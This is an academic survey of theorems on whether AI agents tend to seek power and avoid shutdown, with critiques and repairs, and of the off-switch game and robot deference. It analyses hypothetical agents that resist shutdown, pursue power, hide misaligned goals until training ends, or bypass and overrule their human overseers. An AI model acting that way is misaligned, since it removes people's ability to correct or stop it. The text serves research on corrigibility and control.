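If action a also offers an extra option that is not dominated, the reverse inequalities fail. Action a then has the strictly higher count in some orbits, but may only tie in others, such as the one with a single rewarded state. The paper's suggested application is a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options and adds none, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away.

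Exact copies are hard to find in practice, so Theorem 6.13 looks only at where the agent ends up. It uses recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. From the start of the example there are six: all the time in shutdown, L1, R1 or R2, or half the time in each room on the left or on the right. The theorem concerns an agent that maximises average reward per step, which corresponds to γ = 1, so rewards collected along the way have no effect. Let D and D′ be two sets of these long-run distributions. If D contains a copy of D′, and the states they use do not appear in any other undominated long-run distribution, then

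P(some member of D is optimal) ≥most P(some member of D′ is optimal).

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state. Suppose x is a state where the agent can stay forever, and there is at least one other such state within reach. Then

P(ending up somewhere other than x is optimal) ≥most P(staying in x is optimal),

and if there is a third such state, the reverse inequality fails. The corollary does not mean that the agent avoids entering x. A robot may well cross the centre of a room without spending the rest of its life there. But an agent can never leave a terminal state, so for shutdown there is no difference between entering and staying. This is how Turner and colleagues reach the conclusion that made the paper famous, that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid being shut down.

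### Ten places to end up

A simple example is an environment with a start state and ten absorbing states, which the agent can enter but never leave. One of the ten is shutdown. An agent that maximises average reward goes to the absorbing state with the highest reward. If a reward function gives every state a different reward, then across all its permutations each absorbing state has the highest reward of the ten equally often, so shutdown is best in exactly one permutation in ten. The spacing between the rewards makes no difference. With a hundred absorbing states, shutdown would be best in one permutation in a hundred. In environments like these, avoiding shutdown is optimal in far more than the bare majority of permutations that the corollary guarantees.

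The same counting applies to real games. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* considers a Tic-Tac-Toe position where five moves end the game and a sixth leaves five other final boards reachable. If the rewards for the ten final boards are random and the agent is patient enough, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. In Pac-Man, an agent caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while an agent that survives can reach thousands of other places to settle. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, though very few resemble the game's usual score.

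In the environment with ten absorbing states, the agent tends not to end up in shutdown because shutdown is one option against nine, and the same argument applies to any other absorbing state. If one of the other nine is a charging dock, the dock is also best in only one permutation in ten, so the corollary implies that the agent tends not to end up there either.

### An action with more POWER that is optimal less often

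An action can lead to a state with higher POWER and still be less likely to be optimal, so the result is not true by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. An appendix to the paper gives an example with uniform rewards. At discount rates approaching 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

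An example with three rooms produces these numbers. Suppose the agent can stay in any of rooms A, B and C, or move one way from A to B and from B to C. From the start, it can enter either A or B. An agent in A can still reach all three rooms, so the highest reward available to it averages 3/4, the expected maximum of three uniform draws. An agent in B can reach only two rooms, so its average is 2/3. But entering A is the better move only if A itself has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time, because going through A to reach B or C wastes a step.

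POWER measures how much reward the agent could get on average, so A's POWER fully counts its access to B and C, even though the agent could have reached both rooms sooner by another route. Proposition 6.9 does not apply here, because both actions lead to B and C and no exchange of states turns one action's set of options into part of the other's. The two measures do agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The paper suggests that such forks are fairly common in environments where some actions are irreversible.

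### What the results assume

All of these results assume that the agent can see the complete state of its environment and that the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states, an orbit can be infinite too, and then counting its reward functions may not settle which option more of them favor.

The assumption of exact optimality has odd consequences even in theory. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, so anyone who can buy a ticket counts as able to win under the definition of POWER. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that must choose between two doors. The first leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The second leads to three, but two of these require one particular action from a list so long that the agent would never find them by chance. The second door has more POWER, but an agent that explores at random would find two outcomes behind the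 first door and only one behind the second. They therefore define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows. With uniform rewards, this is 1/2 at the start for an agent acting at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Their theorems about which actions tend to be optimal do not cover such agents. The theorems also assume that the agent maximises its reward function, which Turner later rejected as unrealistic.

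Rewards in these models depend on states, not histories. But an owner who wants a robot to stop when asked, and otherwise to keep working, cares about what happened before the robot switched off. A modeller can build the history into the state, but then "off after a request" and "off without a request" become separate states, which changes the count that the argument about shutdown depends on. Suppose the robot can settle in any of nine rooms, and the model also records which room it was in when it switched off. There are now nine ways of being off and nine of being on, so being off is best in half of all permutations. The corollary still holds for each off state separately, but it no longer implies anything about shutdown in general.

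The environment must also have the right symmetry. Suppose the doors to R1 and R2 send the agent into the wrong room one time in a hundred. The right-hand side no longer contains an exact copy of the left, so Proposition 6.9 does not apply, although the agent's prospects have hardly changed. Theorem 6.13 still applies, because an agent in the wrong room can walk to the other one and stay there. Irregular randomness elsewhere can keep that theorem from applying too, and "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" leaves "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

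The shutdown result assumes that the agent maximises average reward, which amounts to unlimited patience. Suppose shutdown is one step from the start and the other nine absorbing states lie beyond a corridor. With uniform rewards, the probability that shutdown is optimal is 0.5 − 0.4γ. That is 0.1 for a perfectly patient agent, 0.14 at γ = 0.9 and 0.3 at γ = 0.5, so in this case the agent still usually avoids shutdown. But other rewards can reverse the majority. Suppose the twelve states carry penalties of 1, 10, 100 and so on, each ten times the last. At γ = 0.5 the agent should avoid shutdown only if the shutdown penalty is larger than both the corridor's penalty and the smallest penalty among the nine states beyond it. This holds in 54 of every 110 permutations, so shutdown is optimal in the other 56, or about 51 per cent. The paper proves that POWER changes continuously with the discount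 rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. It leaves the corresponding question about optimal actions open.

Finally, counting over an orbit gives every permutation equal weight, but owners, like the delivery robot's, choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues accept this and point out that their results do not require uncertainty about the reward function, because even a single known function has an orbit. But an owner who knows both the reward function and the environment can work out the optimal policy directly. The theorem then adds only information about the other reward functions in the orbit, which the owner did not choose.

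## Objections to the power-seeking theorem and the theorems that followed

The most damaging criticism of the 2021 theorem came from its lead author, and it concerned what training does to a network.

### Turner's own objection

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner argued that reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) does not generally produce the reward-maximising agents that the theorem assumes. Turner and Tadepalli summarise the argument in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), saying that reward changes a network's parameters, and so how it will behave in new situations, but that nothing ensures the network will pursue reward outside its training.

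Suppose the delivery robot's network turns right at a fork with probability 0.5, and the robot turns right, reaches the workshop and gets a reward of 3. A simple training method multiplies that reward by a step size, say 0.1, and by the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability, here 0.5. It adds the result, 0.15, to the parameter that controls the turn, which raises the probability of turning right to about 0.54. A reward of 1 would have raised it to about 0.51. The reward sets the size of the adjustment, but the network need never receive it as an input. The adjustment strengthens whatever made the robot turn right, which could be a tendency to approach green doors.

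A network could still acquire reward as a goal. Turner granted that human brains learn partly from reward and that people often care about something close to it, which is some evidence that a learner can come to value its own training signal. Whether a given network does so is an empirical question. The theorem counts reward functions that a programmer might write, but a prediction about networks depends on the goals they acquire. The proof remains valid if we reinterpret the reward function as an acquired goal. However, the model doesn't include training, so we can't use it to work out which goals are likely.

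On 16 May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his plain-language account of the result. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that its unrealistic picture of reward could damage readers' intuitions. In a 2024 essay he wrote that the idea of AI systems as reward maximisers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He mainly used the essay to criticise a different argument, that training will probably produce a scheming model because more of the possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner thought that counting goals in this way gave practically no evidence about the ordinary training of language models, and he joked that his own two papers had made him an expert on irrelevant counting arguments.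 He still worried about people deliberately turning AI models into autonomous agents, and about misuse by states. He has also said that he remains proud of the 2021 paper.

### Thorstad on shutdown and disempowerment

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks what the theorem contributes to the case that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He argues that this case needs a premise he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

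Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem supports a different premise. If systems avoid shutdown, we can't assume that we could always switch off one that tried to disempower us, but this gives no reason to think that any system would try. Turner and colleagues did conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad finds little argument for the conjecture in the paper, and points out that an agent could seek POWER, in the paper's sense, to save the whales.

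The gap is real, and the best reply is that shutdown matters even if nobody is trying to take over. Switching a system off is the usual way to correct it, and an agent that resists for an innocent reason still removes that means of correction. Getting from there to disempowerment takes further premises, one of which is that the agent's power comes at other people's expense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so meek that the whole group would accept anyone's choice of toppings. Each friend then has complete power over the toppings, and nobody loses by it. Power is at least partly a contest only if people want different things and will not defer.

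Other premises concern training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a policy with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and that the reward it earned would reinforce those goals. Once the policy detected that training was over, it would seek power more directly. If this is right, it fills much of the gap, but the argument is about how networks learn and relies little on the theorem.

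### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection alters the eight-state example by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two of its states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do on the left or the right. By the theorem's reasoning, entering Dreamland is then optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as going left or going right.

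In the environment with ten absorbing states, shutdown had the highest reward in one permutation in ten. Suppose we replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 91 states, in any of which the agent can stay. The agent can now settle in any of 100 states, and the best of them is in Dreamland in 91 per cent of permutations.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, both of which create problems for them. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, developers can easily fix the problem by teaching their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, which also undermines the claim that few agents would choose shutdown because it is only one state. He has some sympathy for the second reply.

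It is the better answer, and defenders can still use a counting argument by counting over the differences an agent cares about instead of over raw states. If the agent cares only which of the nine rooms it is in or whether it is in Dreamland, Dreamland is again one outcome among ten. Turner and Tadepalli count this way in one example, where the reward depends only on which items a game character is carrying. But defenders then have to specify which differences a trained agent will care about, and the theorem doesn't determine that.

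*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also represents shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. It starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that good behaviour is, so it concerns one agent rather than most goals.

### What permuted values say about an agent

The third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of which action would be best under most permutations of them. In the eight-state example, Thorstad gives the agent the values in the first row below, with 0 for the start and both passages. Each of the other rows swaps two of the values.

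| | Shutdown | L1 | L2 | R1 | R2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's values | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown and R2 swapped | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown and L1 swapped | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Go left |

These eight values have 1,680 distinct arrangements. For an agent that maximises average reward, avoiding shutdown is better in 1,210 of them, shutting down is better in 321, and the two tie in 149. The majority is large, and the agent in the first row still shuts itself down. (Thorstad presents the majority against shutdown as holding at every discount rate, but the theorem gives it only for agents that maximise average reward.)

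Thorstad considers the most natural argument for why the count matters, which is that an agent that doesn't avoid shutdown was lucky. With slightly different training, it might have had one of the other permutations of its values, and most of those lead to avoiding shutdown. He replies that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values is just as possible mathematically, but it is not plausible that he could easily have had them the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her multiplies the permutations that favour crime without making him more likely to be a criminal.

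The count does matter if training often fails and its failures do not favour shutdown. Suppose training gives the agent the intended values 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise gives it one of the 1,680 arrangements at random. The agent then has reason to avoid shutdown in about 3.6 per cent of cases (0.05 × 1,210/1,680). If training succeeds only half the time, the figure is 36 per cent. For a dangerous system, even 3.6 per cent may be far too high. But the theorem does not establish how often training fails, or whether its failures are spread evenly over the arrangements. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that theorems that assume almost nothing about an agent's designers show at most that designers should exercise some judgement.

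### Retargetable decision-makers

The first repair came before most of these objections. Turner and Tadepalli found that the 2021 argument requires only that changing the agent's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another, not that the agent be optimal.

They illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The ghost has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so an agent that maximises utility dies in those two and survives in the other four. An agent that minimises utility also dies in two and survives in four. Another of their agents has no utilities. A number from 1 to 6 determines what it does, and it dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise.

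In general, let θ be the setting and let p(A | θ) be the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome in the set A. A decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if some permutation turns every setting that makes A more probable than B into one that makes B more probable than A. Then, in every orbit, at least as many settings favour B as favour A. If n permutations do this, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because we can swap the ghost's utility with the cherry's or with the apple's. An agent that dies under every setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not cover it.

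The theorem also does not cover agents that are too weak to be redirected. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, a learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room. Changing which items earn reward makes no difference, because the agent never finds the ones outside. An algorithm that can explore the nearby rooms can be redirected. Suppose for simplicity that its agent finishes with either a key from the first room or a sword from another. The agent stays if the key is worth more and leaves if the sword is. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that today's agents are safe from the tendency the theorem describes mainly because they cannot yet learn such complicated behaviour.

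The conclusion can reverse depending on whether an agent's rewards are attached to actions or to final outcomes. Suppose that four of the character's five possible actions at the start of the game lead to death and only climbing down is safe. If the rewards are attached to actions, at least four times as many reward settings favour a fatal action as favour climbing down. If they are attached to final outcomes, most settings favour climbing down, because survival leaves more outcomes within reach. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions seems less concerning, and also less useful in practice.

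This repair partly answers Turner's objection about reward. The setting θ can be the reward function used in training, and the trained network need not have reward as its goal, as long as a different reward function would have produced a network that brings about different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals into a capable agent, but they call this speculation. Their theorem still weights permutations equally, as in 2021.

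### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramár (2023) add training to the model. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they assume that the agent learns to optimise a reward function that may differ from the true one. They require only that the learned function lead to behaviour that is optimal under the true one in every state the agent visited during training. They then construct a new situation in which most of the reward functions that meet this condition favour avoiding shutdown.

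In a simplified example, a robot trained in one building moves to another, where it can enter an unfamiliar shutdown state or walk to any of nine unfamiliar rooms. Its training constrains how it values places in the old building, but not how it values these ten. If we treat every permutation of their values as equally likely, shutdown has a one in ten chance of ranking highest, so even a robot that performed perfectly in the old building has a 90 per cent chance of preferring one of the rooms.

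*The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that Krakovna and Kramár's argument still relies on an idealisation, which is now compatibility with training instead of optimality. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that part of their argument is imprecise, and suggests bounding and rounding the rewards so that there are only finitely many reward functions to consider.

In 2024, Turner used an example that raises a more serious doubt. There are 100 million addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 9,999, and researchers trained a network on 992 of them. A function that gets those 992 right can give any answer to the rest, so almost every function compatible with the training is useless at addition. The network nevertheless learned to add. Networks have strong biases towards some ways of generalising, and anyone who counted functions without considering those biases would have predicted failure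 with near certainty. Turner aimed the example at arguments about scheming, but it applies equally to counting training-compatible goals. A robot that learned to stop when asked might also stop when asked in a new building, just as the network solved addition problems it hadn't been trained on.

Still, agents do sometimes learn unwanted goals that are compatible with their training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a place with many keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. He thinks systems trained on broader data are much less prone to this. The example shows that training can leave a goal underdetermined in a way that matters, though the addition network shows that it often does not. Only experiments can settle how often a shutdown preference would survive the move to a new situation.

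### Random desires

Philosophers have also tested instrumental convergence without Markov decision processes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) imagines a perfectly rational, superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random assignment of numbers to possible worlds. Gallow calls a choice convergent, in a weak sense, if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of picking it from n options.

Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or cognitive enhancement, and he distinguishes having more options from having power in any ordinary sense. He also argues that even a valuable thing may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, he says, but he is unlikely to try to become one because the wealth is not worth the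 time it would take.

Chance affects how often an option is Sia's best. Suppose she can have either of two outcomes for certain or toss a coin between two others, and her desire for each outcome is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single number. It is therefore her best option only 29 per cent of the time, whereas someone picking at random among the three options would choose it a third of the time.

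The biases can also work against each other. Suppose heads instead lets Sia choose between two outcomes and tails gives her a third. When the alternatives are two certain outcomes, she takes the gamble 37.5 per cent of the time, more than the one-third expected if she chose at random. When there are four certain outcomes, she takes it 18.75 per cent of the time, less than the one-fifth expected at random. The later choice makes her more likely to gamble and the uncertainty makes her less likely to, and which effect is larger depends on the number of certain outcomes. When asked about a conflict of this kind, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would win. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

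Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He considers agents with random utility functions that face decision trees with finitely many outcomes. He assumes that swapping utilities between outcomes never changes how probable a utility function is, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent among all the outcomes. Each position in the tree gives the agent a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the set in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent will almost surely choose it.

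Real choices usually close off some options while opening others. Tarsney therefore also considers rankings that cover every pair of positions, and proves that none can reliably predict which position a random agent will choose. In his example, one position lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the rest equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are as follows.

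| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, nine worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

We cannot say which position has more predictive "power" without knowing whether agents are more often easy or hard to please. Those that are easy to please want protection from the one bad outcome, and the others want help reaching the one good outcome.

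This difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose taking control is worth 1 to the agent and a failed attempt is worth 0. An agent that expects 0.3 if it leaves things alone should try to take control if its chance of success is above 30 per cent, while one that expects 0.95 should try only if its chance is above 95 per cent. So the theorem predicts more about an agent that could realistically dominate the world than about one with many rivals, whose bids for power are risky and rule out some pleasant alternatives.

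### What holds without optimality

Turner and Tadepalli's is the only one of these repairs that does not assume optimal choice. Krakovna and Kramár's agent acts optimally for the goal it has learned, and the agents in Gallow's and Tarsney's models maximise expected utility. For imperfect agents, the proved result therefore holds only for most settings, and only for procedures that can be redirected from one set of outcomes to another.

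| Result | Drops | Adds | Premise about training it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | Optimal choice, full observability | Retargetability | Changing the reward redirects final outcomes, and the rewards developers choose are not a special minority |
| Krakovna and Kramár | The match between the goal and the true reward | A set of goals compatible with training | The network learns a goal from that set, with no strong bias towards accepting shutdown |
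| Gallow | Markov decision processes and rewards | Random desires over possible worlds | Training leaves desires close to random |
| Tarsney | Discounted rewards | Sets of available lotteries | Training does not favour goals that make power unattractive |

Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but in his model such odds come from assuming that we know nothing about the agent's goals. He does not claim that the goals of real agents will be close to random, and he thinks it is unclear whether aligning them will be hard.

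## The off-switch game: why an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

The theorems about power concern agents with fixed goals, and being switched off is a poor way to achieve most of those goals. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot could have its own reasons to leave its off switch working. The robot in their model wants whatever is best for one human, but it is unsure what that is, and it treats her decision to press the switch as evidence.

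Uncertainty about the goal is not enough by itself to make a robot let itself be switched off. In an ordinary MDP, a robot that is unsure which of two reward functions its owner wants behaves exactly as if its reward were the average of the two, weighted by its prior. The delivery robot did this when it weighed A against B and went to the workshop. But averaging is valid only if the robot can learn nothing more about the reward, and here it can learn from whether a person presses the switch.

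### The game and its payoffs

The game has one round. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the human. She knows U but cannot write her preferences down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once, bypassing her, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait, and she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Waiting is deference because the robot leaves the decision to her, including whether it stays on.

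| Robot's move | If she would let it go ahead | If she would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff because the robot aims to maximize the human's utility. The robot would bypass her only if it expected her to choose badly.

### Why waiting is never worse

A rational human lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and switches it off otherwise. If the robot waits for her decision, it gets U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)]. A robot that doesn't wait must make the same move whatever U is, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0).

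Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least E[U] and at least 0, which gives

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The inequality is strict if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. If acting looks good on average, the gain from waiting is E[max(−U, 0)], the expected harm that the human would prevent.

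Waiting is better than both acting and switching off only if the human's decision depends on U. If lightning decided instead, and let the robot continue with probability p, waiting would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with an earlier attempt by Soares and colleagues, who adjusted an agent's utility function to make it accept shutdown but at best made it indifferent.

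They also compare their theorem to a standard result about the value of information, proved by the mathematician I. J. Good in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can look out of the window first, and at worst she will do what she would have done anyway. In the game, the robot learns from the human's choice whether U is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know to choose between acting and stopping.

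Good's theorem also rests on assumptions, and in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) doubts that AI systems will meet them. The agent must maximise expected utility, information must be free, and the agent must be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. Exact revision is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives any probability to revising wrongly should refuse free information in some situation. Agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, sometimes avoid information too, because evidence can mislead them. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. These points remove the guarantee, but they do not show how often a real system would refuse to ask.

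### A worked example

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 1. Acting at once is worth 0.5. Waiting for a rational human is worth

E[max(U, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. This comes to 0.5 × 0.691 + 1 × 0.352, or about 0.70. The robot thinks there is a 31 per cent chance that the action would be bad for her, and the extra 0.20 is the expected harm she would prevent.

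Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, however much is at stake. A good action then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.698(1 − e) − 0.198e. This is more than 0.5 only if e is below about 22 per cent.

If the mean stays at 0.5 but the standard deviation falls to 0.25, the robot thinks there is only a 2.3 per cent chance that the action is bad. Waiting for a perfect human is then worth 0.502, and the limit on e drops to about 0.4 per cent, so a person who makes one mistake in 200 decisions is no longer worth asking. Whenever acting looks good on average, the limit is E[max(−U, 0)] divided by E|U|, which is the expected harm she could prevent as a share of the expected size of the action's effect, good or bad.

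So deference depends on the robot being uncertain and the human being reliable, and the more certain the robot is, the more reliable she must be. A robot that is sure U is 0.5 gets 0.5 by waiting for a perfect human and 0.5(1 − e) by waiting for one with error rate e. It also gets 0.5 by acting alone, so any error rate above zero is enough to make it do so. The game also assumes that waiting doesn't lower the robot's payoff. If waiting lowered it by just 0.01, the robot with the standard deviation of 0.25 would not wait even for a perfect human.

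Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the passenger has very poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

### Two models of human error

A constant error rate is a crude model, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a softmax model, in which the human lets the robot go ahead with an action worth U to her with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). She is nearly rational when β is close to 0 and decides almost at random when it is very large. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 3 about 95 per cent of the time, but one worth 0.1 only 52 per cent.

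If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is the difference between two terms. The first is σ² multiplied by the average rise in the human's chance of approving per unit of U, which measures how well her decisions track her interests. The second, which is subtracted, is the size of μ multiplied by the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her approval doesn't rise with U, the first term is zero and waiting cannot be the better choice.

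In this model, with μ positive, waiting is better exactly when β is below σ²/(2μ). This limit is 1 for the first robot above and 0.0625 for the second. At the limit, her overall error rate equals the probability that the action is bad, which is also the robot's error rate if it always acts. The table keeps the mean at 0.5 and compares her highest tolerable error rate in the two models.

| Standard deviation | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Limit if errors ignore the stakes | Limit if errors follow the softmax model |
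|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.698 | 22% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.542 | 7% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.502 | 0.4% | 2.3% |

The robot can tolerate more softmax errors because people make them mostly when the action matters little. For the most confident robot here, the tolerable error rates under the two models differ by a factor of more than five, so a designer would need to know what kinds of mistakes people make as well as how many.

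Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that normal beliefs and softmax errors are often unnatural assumptions. They represent an imperfect human as someone who is rational with some probability and otherwise picks the worse option, as if she were trying to minimise her own utility. The probability can differ between good and bad actions. The robot then needs five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the chance that she decides correctly in each case. Waiting is worth

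P(good) × P(she approves, if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(she approves, if bad) × average harm.

(The printed theorem has the wrong probability in the second term, but the proof has the right one.)

This allows the human to make one kind of error more often than the other, which the softmax model rules out. Take the first robot again, with a standard deviation of 1. If the human approves every good action but stops only one bad action in ten, asking her is worth 0.52, so the robot should ask. If she stops every bad action but also rejects three good ones in ten, asking is worth 0.49, so the robot should act on its own. A robot inclined to act loses nothing by asking someone who approves everything, but can lose a lot by asking someone who is too cautious. This is a troubling result for safety because people usually want a cautious supervisor.

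Wängberg and colleagues claim too much when they present their formula as covering any pattern of human error. It multiplies averages, so it is exact only if the human's mistakes do not depend on how good or how bad the action is. The softmax human with β = 1 approves about 71 per cent of the good actions and 36 per cent of the bad ones. The formula then gives waiting a value of 0.43 instead of the correct 0.50, because it does not account for her mistakes tending to be small.

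### Listening without obeying

Human error also means that the value of information no longer guarantees that the robot should defer. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes that the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking Alice has an expected value of 40.5 if she is perfectly reliable. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, because she misspeaks, deceives herself or has a strategic reason to mislead Rob, booking without asking is better.

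Suppose her answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time and she says no. The chance that she would like the hotel falls from 90 per cent to about 16 per cent. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose only 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8 and Rob books it anyway. Good's theorem holds here, because listening never makes Rob worse off, but it applies to an agent that hears the evidence and then chooses freely. Deferring means giving up the option of booking after a refusal, and no theorem about information shows that this is worthwhile when the answer may be wrong.

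Neth points out that a robot like Rob might carry out an irreversible plan, such as a climate fix that permanently turns the sky orange, without asking anyone. Rob is behaving sensibly if his beliefs are reasonable. But the theorem was attractive because deference seemed not to depend on the details of the robot's beliefs, and it does depend on them once people make mistakes.

### What obedience costs

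In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a longer interaction in which a human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot uses all her past orders to estimate what she wants. They proved that the best such robot never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The best robot always obeys only if she is perfectly rational, so a robot that always obeys a fallible person serves her less well than it could.

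For example, suppose a woman is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, and orders the drink she prefers 80 per cent of the time. After three orders for tea and one for coffee, the odds are 16 to 1 that she prefers tea. A robot that ignores the last order and makes tea is right 94 per cent of the time. But this calculation treats her preference as fixed, as Milli and colleagues' model does. If she wanted coffee that morning, the robot has treated a change in her preference as a mistake in her order.

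In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only those of the human's orders that were best for her. When the human was less rational, the robot took longer to learn from her but eventually gained a larger advantage over blind obedience. How the robot estimates her preferences also matters. A robot with no prior, which acts on the preferences that best explain her orders, follows her first order whenever any robot that infers preferences from orders would. Its behavior also stays the same if it misjudges how error-prone she is, whereas the theoretically optimal robot's behavior can change.

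The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about, because the robot then disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model does less damage and makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have agreed with each one had it been the first. If it would have agreed less often than the theory predicts, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience until their models are better.

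### Fully updated deference

Keeping the robot uncertain might stop its deference from fading as it learns, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that this also makes the robot less useful. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that knows little about what people want cannot pick a good action to propose.

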